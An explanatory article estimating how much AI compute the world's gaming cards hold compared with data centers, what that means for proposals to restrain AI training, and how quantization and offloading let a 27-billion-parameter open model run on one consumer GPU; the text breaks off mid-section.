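# Consumer gaming hardware as widely distributed AI compute

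## Why AI runs on gaming hardware, and what it needs from it

Consumer hardware means the computers and graphics cards sold to individuals, including gaming cards, consoles, Macs and small desktop machines for AI. Most AI computing happens in data centers that hold thousands of specialized chips, but gaming cards do the same kind of arithmetic as these chips, and Nvidia makes both. Someone with a good gaming PC can run a capable language model at home, adapt it, and to a limited extent help train a new one over the internet. This matters to any government that wants to slow AI down, because inspectors can visit a data center far more easily than every house with a gaming PC.

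### Why a graphics card suits a neural network

A 3D game draws each frame by repeating the same small calculations a huge number of times. To turn the player's view, the machine multiplies the coordinates of every corner of every object by the same grid of numbers, called a matrix. Then it works out a color for each of several million pixels. One corner's result does not depend on another's, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units, called a graphics processing unit (GPU), can calculate many of them at the same time. A graphics card is a GPU on a board with its own memory.

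A neural network involves much the same work. It consists of layers, each holding a matrix of numbers called weights, or parameters. A picture or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by its weights, adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), calls a deep learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

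Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly, from the last layer back to the first, to shrink the error. It repeats this with a great many examples. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to get answers. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, notes that 3D graphics chips suit this work because their designers built them to do such multiplications in parallel. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that made it much easier to use its cards for things other than graphics.

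Two gaming cards produced the result that won over most of the field. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, used them to train an image-recognition network, later named AlexNet, on a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with 60 million weights that learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, going through the whole set about 90 times in five to six days. Each card, an Nvidia GTX 580, had only 3 gigabytes (GB) of memory, too little for the network, so the researchers put half on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. In that year's ImageNet contest, where software sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, their entry failed to put the right label among its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against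 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of images. A single network got 18.2%, still far ahead of the runner-up. According to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), four entrants used GPUs in 2012, and by 2014 the number was 110, nearly all of them.

### Arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth

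Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the memory on the cards and the time they were willing to wait mainly limited the size of their network. The waiting time depends partly on how fast a chip calculates and partly on how fast it can fetch numbers from its memory. A machine's memory capacity and these two speeds therefore determine what it can do with a model.

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them a chip does each second. Many writers use one term for both, so *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, which measures the size of a job, from FLOP/s, which measures the speed of a machine. Training AlexNet took very roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Running one photograph through the network takes about 1.4 billion FLOP, adjusting the weights roughly triples that, and training went through 1.2 million photographs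 90 times. The H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which each take up 16 binary digits. At that speed, the week of training in the bedroom would shrink to about eight minutes.

The H100 has become the yardstick for comparing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent in its draft treaty as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The research group Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, because the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* compares 8-bit rather than 16-bit speeds, but the ratio between two chips is about the same in most cases. *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), from the hardware comparison site Codesota, lists Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card at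 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about a fifth of an H100-equivalent.

Five of these cards cannot necessarily replace an H100 at every task. The unit measures only theoretical arithmetic speed and doesn't account for memory. Epoch AI itself calls it an imperfect proxy, and even an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its rated speed, according to *How to Scale Your Model*.

Memory capacity sets the minimum hardware needed to hold a model (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). A 16-bit weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB, plus some memory for the text it is processing. An H100 has 80 GB and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB. Storing each weight with fewer bits shrinks a model considerably but lowers its quality somewhat.

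Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units. An H100's is about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. In the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit weight at that rate, the chip could do nearly 600 operations. If the program does only two operations with that weight, the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

### Reading the question and writing the answer

This happens when a language model generates text. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A prompt's tokens are all available from the start, so the model can process them together, and the chip can fetch each weight once and use it on every token. The model must generate its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it, and the chip must fetch the weights again for each one. Ma and Patterson of Google conclude that arithmetic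 speed often limits prompt processing (prefill), while memory limits generation (decode).

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case: one chip, a short text, and a model that uses all of its weights for every token. Fetching and calculating can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per token = the larger of
- bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth
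- 2 FLOP × number of weights × number of requests ÷ arithmetic speed

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. When an H100 runs the 8-billion-weight model for a single user, fetching the 16 GB of weights takes 4.8 milliseconds per token, and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. The chip can therefore generate at most about 210 tokens a second, and doubling its arithmetic speed would not raise that limit.

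Reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 times as much arithmetic as writing one token, but the chip still fetches the weights only once. The arithmetic takes about 16 milliseconds and the fetch takes 4.8 milliseconds, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. Writing the same number of tokens takes almost five seconds.

The rule has exceptions for very short and very long prompts. *SPAD* (2025), a paper on designing separate chips for the two phases, found on a simulated H100 that bandwidth matters more for prompts of around 64 tokens, because each weight is reused across too few tokens. Very long prompts also put more pressure on memory.

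The most important exception for home use is the number of users. A data center can answer many people at once, fetching each weight from memory once and using it for everyone's next token. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can serve close to 300 requests at once before the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. Until then, extra users add almost no time, which is a large part of why companies can sell answers cheaply. A person at home is usually the only user. With one request, an H100's arithmetic units would be busy about a third of one percent of the time, and a machine with much slower arithmetic but equally fast memory would generate text just as quickly. Memory speed therefore matters more for running a model alone at home than the H100-equivalent figure suggests.

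### Making a model and using one

Training is more like reading than writing, because all the example text is available in advance. The chips can process it in large batches, so arithmetic speed matters a great deal. Training also takes far more computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly nine million times AlexNet's total. A single RTX 5090 running at full speed would need about 600 years to do that much arithmetic, and the model would not fit in its memory.

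Developers handle this by using many chips at once. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time.

Outsiders can take advantage of that only if they have the weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once someone has downloaded them, the developer can't cut off access by closing an account or shutting down a server. Weights are as easy to copy as any other file, and Barnett points out that nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a model is gone.

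The top open models need more than "a few GPUs". The weights of one such model take up about 1,000 GB, according to Barnett. Holding them takes 32 RTX 5090s or thirteen H100s, and the H100s would cost around $400,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. A small company could afford either setup, but neither is a home computer. Running a model of that size at home would require shrinking it a great deal or using a consumer machine with far more memory than a gaming card has.

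### Slowing some AI and not the rest

Proposals for restraining AI rely heavily on the difference between training AI and using it. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let people keep using existing AI. Barnett defends this priority by arguing that training is much easier to restrain than inference, because a regulator has to find only a few huge clusters of chips rather than every small one. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, so they are advocates' accounts of what governments could achieve. The 600 years are evidence that the difference in scale they rely on is real.

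Selective slowing means holding back some kinds of AI while others continue. The dividing line can be the size of a training run, as in the draft treaty, or the type of system or research. Barnett mentions requiring developers to use certain safety techniques in training, or making certain categories of research proceed more cautiously. Barnett argues that governments would need largely the same monitoring for this as for a complete halt.

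Privately held hardware limits some kinds of selective slowing more than others. The compute floor is the computing power that stays in private hands even if data centers are closed or inspected. Its owners can keep running the models they have already downloaded. That need not weaken a rule about giant training runs, because no gaming PC can carry one out. A rule against a particular use of small models would be harder to enforce, because it would have to cover private machines that nobody monitors.

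Gaming hardware might also matter for the most dangerous AI systems, not only for the spread of smaller ones. Barnett writes that if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible. Frontier training in 2026 takes far more than that. If the 10,000 GPUs at the low end of Barnett's range are H100s, matching their arithmetic alone would take about 47,000 RTX 5090s, and the home internet connections between them would be far slower than the cables inside a data center. But the most dangerous systems could also reach private machines without being trained there, if a developer released the weights or a thief took them. The obstacle would then be memory, because a model the size of today's top open models has 1,000 GB of weights and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory.

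## How much computing power the world's gaming cards hold

Most gaming cards are far slower than an RTX 5090, but there are many of them. The world's desktop gaming cards add up to roughly 3 to 10 million H100-equivalents, probably about 6 million, while AI data centers were running about 38 million in early December 2026. Nobody publishes the figure for gaming cards, so this estimate comes from the number of cards and their estimated average speed relative to an H100.

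### Counting the cards

Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, tracks shipments of graphics cards for desktop PCs (add-in boards, or AIBs). Peddie reported shipments of 12.0 million cards for the third quarter of 2025 (*Global add-in board market*, 2025) and 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*).

The number of cards in use is much less certain. Jon Peddie Research forecasts this "installed base" several years ahead, and the forecast keeps changing. In December 2024, the firm's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) forecast 119 million cards by the end of 2028. A year later Peddie expected 152 million by 2029, and the firm's next quarterly update raised that to 172 million, according to the trade site I-Connect007. The mid-2026 forecast is 193 million by 2030.

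Sales figures give a rough check on these forecasts. Manufacturers shipped 26.3 million cards in the first three quarters of 2024 (TechPowerUp's figures for the first two quarters plus 8.1 million for the third), a pace of about 35 million a year. In the year to June 2026 they shipped about 47 million. At those rates, an installed base of 160 million, which is between the two forecasts for 2029, would equal three and a half to four and a half years of sales. People keep cards for longer than this, so 160 million may be low, and the old forecast of 119 million looks too low. Nvidia's GTX 1650 came out in 2019 and was still the fifth most common model among PC gamers in November 2025, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*.

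Add-in boards don't include the graphics chips in gaming laptops, although a laptop chip, the RTX 4060 Laptop, topped that list. Jon Peddie Research's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025) counts 65 million PC processors shipped in one quarter and forecasts that 25% of PCs will have a separate graphics chip. That would be about 16 million chips, 4 million more than the number of boards. Laptops might then add a third to the number of machines but less to the computing power, because laptop chips run slower to limit heat. The estimate below leaves laptops out.

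### From cards to H100-equivalents

Manufacturers usually advertise a graphics chip's speed on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's recent gaming cards multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers at twice that rate, and so does the chip in Sony's PlayStation 5 when a program packs the numbers in pairs. The conversions below double the advertised speed and divide it by the H100's 989 trillion operations per second. The Mac's speed isn't doubled, because its chip handles 16-bit and 32-bit numbers at about the same rate.

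| Machine | 16-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents | Machines to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, the top gaming card | 209.5 trillion | 0.21 | 5 |
| RTX 5070, upper mid-range (2025) | 62 trillion | 0.06 | 16 |
| RTX 3060, mid-range (2021) | 26 trillion | 0.03 | 38 |
| PlayStation 5 | 21 trillion | 0.02 | 48 |
| MacBook Air with Apple's M2 chip (2022) | 3.6 trillion | 0.004 | 275 |

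The average computing power of a gaming card depends on which cards people own. The best evidence is the monthly hardware survey of Steam, Valve's PC games store. In July 2026 the RTX 3060 was the most common model, with 3.71% of users, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* puts the RTX 5070 at 3.62%. No single model dominates, so the average depends on many models. Most of the ten most common cards in November 2025 were mid-range Nvidia models from the previous two generations. By Nvidia's specifications, they range from about 6 trillion operations per second for the old GTX 1650 to about 44 trillion for the RTX 4060 Ti.

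A minority of much faster cards pulls the average up. It could hardly be as high as 60 trillion, because the typical card would then have to be about as fast as an RTX 5070. It could hardly be much below 20 trillion either, since that would make the typical card slower than a 2021 mid-range model. A middle value of 35 trillion is a judgment, not a measurement, but it gives:

160 million cards × 35 trillion = 5.6 × 10^21 operations per second

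5.6 × 10^21 ÷ 989 trillion = 5.7 million H100-equivalents

If the cards average 20 trillion, the total is 3.2 million, and if they average 60 trillion, it is 9.7 million. The number of cards affects the total less. Using 119 million cards with the lower average and 193 million with the higher one widens the range only to 2.4–11.7 million.

Adding consoles would not change the total much. A hundred million PlayStation 5s would come to about 2 million H100-equivalents, and Sony does not let owners install their own software on them. An ordinary Mac adds even less computing power than a console. The larger Macs are several times faster than the one in the table, but their main attraction for AI is memory.

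### Next to the data centers

Epoch AI's running count of AI chips is a good comparison because it excludes gaming cards. Its *Methodology* limits the count to chips such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The total was just over 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch first published the count in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The more recent *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million, of which 12 to 16 million were already running, since chips take months to install.

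By March 31, 2026, the running total was 20.2 million, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis. The stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but growth has since slowed a little, to 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of the group's recent findings. At that rate, the total would reach about 38 million in eight more months.

Epoch AI's map of large data centers leads to nearly the same number. It lists 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that rate all 99 would hold about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the map estimates that the map covered 46% of the world's running AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Dividing 17 million by 46% gives about 37 million worldwide. This suggests that Epoch's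 chip count has kept growing at about the assumed rate, but it is not an independent test, because Epoch derives the 46% from that count.

Gaming cards therefore hold about 15% as much computing power as AI data centers, or somewhere between 9% and 25%. This ratio has fallen fast. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, which implies that the chips sold by the end of 2024 came to only about 7 million H100-equivalents, roughly the same as gaming cards at the time. By the end of 2025, gaming cards held about a third as much computing power as data centers.

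Data centers are adding computing power far faster than gamers are by buying new cards. If the 47 million cards sold in the year to June 2026 had all been as fast as an RTX 5070, they would have added about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Why 6 million overstates what anyone could use

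An H100-equivalent in a data center differs a great deal in practice from one made of 38 RTX 3060s, because the data center's owner can put its chips to work on a single job. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's gaming cards belong to something like 160 million people.

If one owner in ten lent a card to a common project for eight hours a day, the project would have about 190,000 H100-equivalents, averaged over the day. That level of participation would be an enormous success for any volunteer scheme. With one owner in a hundred, the project would have about 19,000. The largest AI data center in the world had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. The largest now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has almost 1.5 million.

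Even if owners were willing, slow home connections would limit the project. An H100 can send the 16 GB of weights of an 8-billion-weight model to another H100 in the same server in a few hundredths of a second. Over a home connection that uploads 50 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 43 minutes. Machines that train one model together have to exchange updates repeatedly, so most of the cards' computing power would go unused unless the project used methods that need far less communication. Volunteers have trained models over the internet with such methods, on a much smaller scale.

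The cards' owners would also have to pay for electricity, at household prices. Nvidia rates the RTX 3060 at 170 watts, so the 38 cards that match an H100 draw about 6.5 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 kilowatts for the H100 itself. If all 160 million cards drew 170 watts each, they would need about 27 gigawatts before counting the rest of the PC, which is more than twice New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

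Each card's small memory limits what it can do alone. In November 2025 a third of Steam users had 8 GB of graphics memory, 19% had 12 GB and 8% had 16 GB, according to Wccftech. By July 2026 the 16 GB share had grown to 25.9%, just above the 8 GB share of 25.3%.

Part of that jump was probably a correction, because Valve admitted in February that its survey had misreported the memory of some cards (NewMaxx, 2026, *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*). Cards sold over those eight months would make up about a fifth of an installed base of 160 million, so nearly all of them would have needed 16 GB to raise the 16 GB share by 18 percentage points. The popular RTX 5070 has only 12 GB, though Steam's users may upgrade more often than other people. If the July share does hold for all cards, about 41 million have 16 GB. The same 8-billion-weight model would fill that memory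 before processing any text.

These discounts matter most for anyone trying to combine the cards. Someone who runs a model at home needs no one else's consent and no fast link to other machines, and the model's speed usually depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. The RTX 3060 has about 11% of an H100's memory bandwidth but less than 3% of its arithmetic speed. A better measure of the compute floor for private use is the number of cards with enough memory to run a useful model, which is in the tens of millions.

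### The memory shortage of 2026

The AI boom has also made gaming cards more expensive. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that the same companies supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and that demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all these industries in 2025. A Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the largest in 25 years in the business.

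Gaming cards need memory chips too. In early 2026 the RTX 5070 was selling for about 15% above its $549 list price, or roughly $630, according to *Nvidia’s RTX 5070 seemingly crushes memory shortages to reign supreme*, published by 3DTested. That figure covers one model at one time, but Peddie also describes prices rising across the market in the second quarter, and attributes the rise to memory, tariffs and the war in Iran.

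Higher prices had not reduced sales by the middle of the year. Shipments normally fall in the second quarter, but they rose 10% from the first quarter and were 6.6% higher than a year earlier. Sales of expensive cards rose most sharply, and Peddie suggests that people hurried to buy before prices climbed further. Over the same year, shipments of desktop processors fell by a third, so many buyers were probably putting new cards into old PCs. If Peddie is right, some of these buyers would otherwise have bought in later quarters, and the shortage may still lead to a drop in sales.

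The firm expects shipments to fall by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2030. Its record on this is poor. In December 2024 it forecast a fall of 6% a year, but within a year quarterly shipments had risen by almost half. Even if shipments do fall this time, the number of cards in use would shrink much more slowly, because gamers keep cards for years. Some still own GTX 1650s, a model that went on sale more than seven years ago.

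## Running a 27-billion-parameter language model on one gaming card

In August 2026 the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. It handles text, images and video, and can carry out multi-step jobs on a computer. At 16 bits each, its weights take up 54 GB, and even an RTX 5090 has only 32 GB of memory. People run it on gaming cards by using compressed copies, which several groups publish. The smallest is about a ninth of the original size. Unsloth, a company that makes such copies, counted more than 5.1 million downloads of its versions in five days, though one person may download several.

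### Weights and working memory

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, 27 billion weights would take 13.5 GB, but actual 4-bit files are larger. Migdał (2026), in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, tested one of 17 GB, or about 5 bits per weight. The extra space goes to scale factors, which turn the stored codes back into weights, and to layers that the file's makers keep at higher precision because rounding harms them more.

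The card also has to hold the model's working memory, the key-value cache. A language model's attention layers relate each token to the ones before it. For every token, such a layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It compares later tokens with the key to work out how relevant the earlier token is, and the value supplies the information to pass on. Storing both saves the model from recomputing them at each step, but the store grows with every token. AkitaOnRails' *Testing Open Source and Commercial LLMs* (2026) gives the formula:

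cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

A head is one of several sets of keys and values that a layer keeps side by side. In Qwen3.8-27B, according to Qwen, 16 of the 64 layers use full attention, and each has 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the cache grows by:

2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token

The model accepts up to 262,144 tokens without modification. A text of that length would need a 17.2 GB cache, slightly more than the 4-bit weights. Only 16 of the 64 layers have a cache that grows with the text, and the other 48 condense the earlier text into a block of fixed size. If all 64 layers had a growing cache, it would take 69 GB.

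Migdał finds that an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, can hold the 17 GB model file and about 64,000 tokens of text. That is plenty for a conversation but can be too little for programming, where the model has to keep files and command output in its context. AkitaOnRails' coding sessions took between 39,000 and 156,000 tokens.

### Rounding, step by step

A quantization program splits the weights into small groups and stores one scale for each group. It divides each weight by its group's scale and stores the nearest whole number. Suppose the largest of the five weights in a group is 0.70. Four bits allow 16 codes, and a simple scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight should become 7, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. With 2 bits, the same scheme has only −1, 0 and 1, so the scale is 0.70.

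| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored 4-bit code | Restored from 4 bits | Restored from 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.34 | −3.4 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.48 | −4.8 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.70 |

When the model runs, the chip multiplies each code by its scale and uses the restored weight. The arithmetic usually still happens at 16 bits, so the savings are in memory and in the time it takes to fetch the weights.

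One unusually large weight can make the rest of its group much less accurate. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 1.0 and the other four would all round to zero. Small groups limit how many weights are affected, but every group needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which raises the total for 27 billion weights from 13.5 to 15.2 GB.

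### Rounding with less damage

Plain rounding treats each weight separately, but a layer's output is a sum of many weights multiplied by their inputs, so one error can offset another. To use this, a method called GPTQ first runs sample text, known as calibration text, through the model to measure which inputs rise and fall together. It then rounds the weights in order, and after each one it adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error. Suppose the inputs for the weights 0.14 and 0.03 are always equal, so the weights act like a single weight of 0.17. Plain rounding turns them into 0.10 and 0, a total of 0.10. GPTQ rounds 0.14 to 0.10 and adds the missing 0.04 to the next weight, which becomes 0.07 and rounds to 0.10. This gives a total of 0.20, which is closer to 0.17.

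Another method, AWQ, uses calibration text to find the weights that multiply the largest inputs, since errors in those do the most harm. It enlarges these weights before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor. For example, doubling a weight of 0.14 gives 0.28, which rounds to 0.30. Because the input is halved, the weight acts like 0.15, which is closer to the original than the 0.10 that plain rounding would give.

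The inference company General Compute compared AWQ and GPTQ on models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Both cut memory use from 15.5 to 4.8 GB. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.24 to 6.41 with AWQ and to 6.58 with GPTQ. But perplexity is a weak test. The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations* describes many methods that preserved perplexity but still produced useless models.

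The choice of calibration text may also affect which abilities a model keeps after quantization. Joshua8 AI found that an AWQ version of one model scored 2 points higher than an ordinary 4-bit version on school math and 2 points lower on general knowledge. It attributed the difference to the calibration text, though gaps that small could also be due to chance.

These methods all work on a finished model, but a developer can instead include the rounding in training. The program rounds the weights whenever it runs an example but applies each correction to a precise copy, so the final weights still work after rounding. Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, cites DeepSeek-V4 as a model trained at 8 and 4 bits from the start.

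Many such models use a 4-bit floating-point format. Its codes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. Unlike whole-number codes, which are evenly spaced, these are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Nvidia's newest gaming cards can multiply these numbers directly, so the format speeds up the arithmetic as well as fetching weights from memory. Nvidia's own version of the format, NVFP4, has a scale for every 16 weights.

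Applying a floating-point format after training seems to work less well than training the model with it. In personal tests reported in *Quantization Insights*, slb350 found that a closely related format did better than ordinary 4-bit files when the model had trained with it, and worse when it was applied later. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*, a post on the blog collectgarbage, compared commercial services running two large open models. GLM 5.2, which outside companies had cut to 4 bits after training, used 6% more tokens per problem than the developer's 8-bit version and sometimes kept generating until it hit the length limit. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was trained for 4 bits, behaved much more consistently. This evidence is only suggestive, because the services may differ in other ways.

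The same kind of rounding works on the key-value cache. At 8 bits per number, the cache for 262,144 tokens shrinks from 17.2 to 8.6 GB. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, a version made for the RTX 5090, combines 4-bit weights with an 8-bit cache and fits the full length on the card. Its makers checked accuracy on only 20 questions, which is enough to detect a large drop but little else. AI-Radar's *Performance Analysis of Qwen3.5-27b with Quantization* reports a somewhat better test of 8-bit caches by a Reddit user, who ran a coding benchmark ten times for each combination of 8-bit and 16-bit weights and caches and found no difference beyond chance.

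Google's TurboQuant can use as few as 3 bits per number, which would shrink the full cache to about 3.2 GB. It first applies a random rotation to each list of numbers, spreading any unusually large value across the list so that no single number forces a coarse scale. After rounding, it stores one more bit per number to correct part of the rounding error. Google reports no loss of accuracy, but according to AkitaOnRails, the popular programs for running models at home did not yet support TurboQuant in April 2026.

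### How fast it can run

With a single user, memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text, so Erdil's formula reduces to:

highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token, so the chip has to read the whole 17 GB file each time. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB per second and can therefore generate at most 105 tokens per second. An RTX 4090, at about 1,008 GB per second, can reach 59. The chip also has to read the cache, which adds 4.2 GB after 64,000 tokens of text and lowers the RTX 5090's limit to about 85.

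Real speeds are lower. Hessling, in *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, measured 52 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 with the previous Qwen model of the same size. That setup used 20 GB of memory, which implies a ceiling of about 90. Shrinking the file also helps less than the formula suggests. On a workstation card with the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090, ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026) reports 79 tokens per second for a version of Qwen3.8-27B with 4.8 bits per weight and 116 for one with 2.6 bits. The second file is 47% smaller, which should nearly double the speed, but the speed rises by only 48%. As fetching the weights takes less time, other work, such as restoring them and running the layers one after another, takes a larger share of the total. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* also attributes severe slowdowns to software,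 and advises against judging a setup by its speed with an empty context.

Speculative decoding gets around the ceiling. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, much as it would process a prompt. If several predictions are right, the card produces several tokens for one read of the weights. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* reports that a 1.4 GB draft model raised the large model's speed on an RTX 5090 from 82 to 156 tokens per second without changing its output.

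### When the model does not fit

Offloading means keeping part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, or even on disk. The program typically has the main processor handle the layers stored there. The two fetching times add up:

time per token = (bytes on the card ÷ card bandwidth) + (bytes in ordinary memory ÷ its bandwidth)

Ordinary memory is much slower than a graphics card's memory. AkitaOnRails puts older desktop memory (DDR4) at 50 GB per second, and recent memory reaches around 80. An RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 448 GB per second, could hold 12 GB of the dense model, with the other 5 GB in recent ordinary memory. Reading the card's share takes 27 milliseconds per token, and reading the rest takes 63. This limits the speed to 11 tokens per second, compared with 26 if the whole file fit on the card. Disks are far slower, and even a fast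 one, at 7 GB per second, adds a seventh of a second per token for each gigabyte it holds.

Qwen3.8-27B produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so the wait can be long even at 11 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. At the highest effort setting, Migdał's science questions took around 8,000 tokens of reasoning each. Generating those tokens takes about twelve minutes per question at 11 tokens per second, and about two and a half minutes at Hessling's 52.

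Offloading slows a mixture-of-experts model much less. Many of its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an earlier model from the same team, has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4.5 bits per weight, it takes up about 20 GB but reads only about 1.7 GB per token. All the experts still have to be accessible, because the next token may need different ones.

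| Model and where it sits | Read per token | Highest tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 27B, all on an RTX 5090 | 17 GB | 105 |
| Dense 27B, 12 GB on an RTX 5060 Ti and 5 GB in ordinary memory | 17 GB | 11 |
| Mixture of experts 35B, all on an RTX 5090 | 1.7 GB | about 1,050 |
| Mixture of experts 35B, 12 GB on an RTX 5060 Ti and 8 GB in ordinary memory | 1.7 GB | about 90 |

The last row assumes that each token uses the card's memory and ordinary memory in proportion to how much of the model each holds. Programs can do better by keeping the parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers, on the card and leaving only experts in ordinary memory.

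AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE* reports that a user ran this model on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti at 41 to 44 tokens per second, with the context length set to 100,000 tokens. The 4-bit file should be larger than 16 GB, so part of it was probably in ordinary memory. The speed is about half the theoretical limit and four times what the dense model could reach on the same card. The measured speed for reading input was 1,154 tokens per second, so with a text of almost 100,000 tokens, the user would have waited nearly a minute and a half for the first word of the answer.

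A dense model can still be the better choice if it fits. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) compares the dense Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model that has almost 15 times as many weights but uses only 17 billion of them per token. The dense model does better on some coding tests, and the larger model does better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. At 4 bits per weight, the larger model needs about 200 GB of memory, far more than a gaming card has, though some Macs have enough.

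### What compression costs in ability

Compressing a model to 8 bits barely reduces its accuracy. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested the Llama 3.1 models, which range from 8 to 405 billion weights, on academic benchmarks and practical tasks. The 8-bit floating-point versions had no measurable loss in accuracy, and well-tuned 8-bit integer versions lost 1 to 3%. Versions with 4-bit weights did about as well as the 8-bit integer ones.

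Migdał's tests of Qwen3.8-27B go lower. They cover graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), following detailed instructions (IFBench), and 89 multi-step command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1). The uncompressed model matched Qwen's published scores of 89.2%, 79.5% and 73.0%. The names of the compressed files are misleading, so the table also shows the average bits per weight, calculated from the file sizes.

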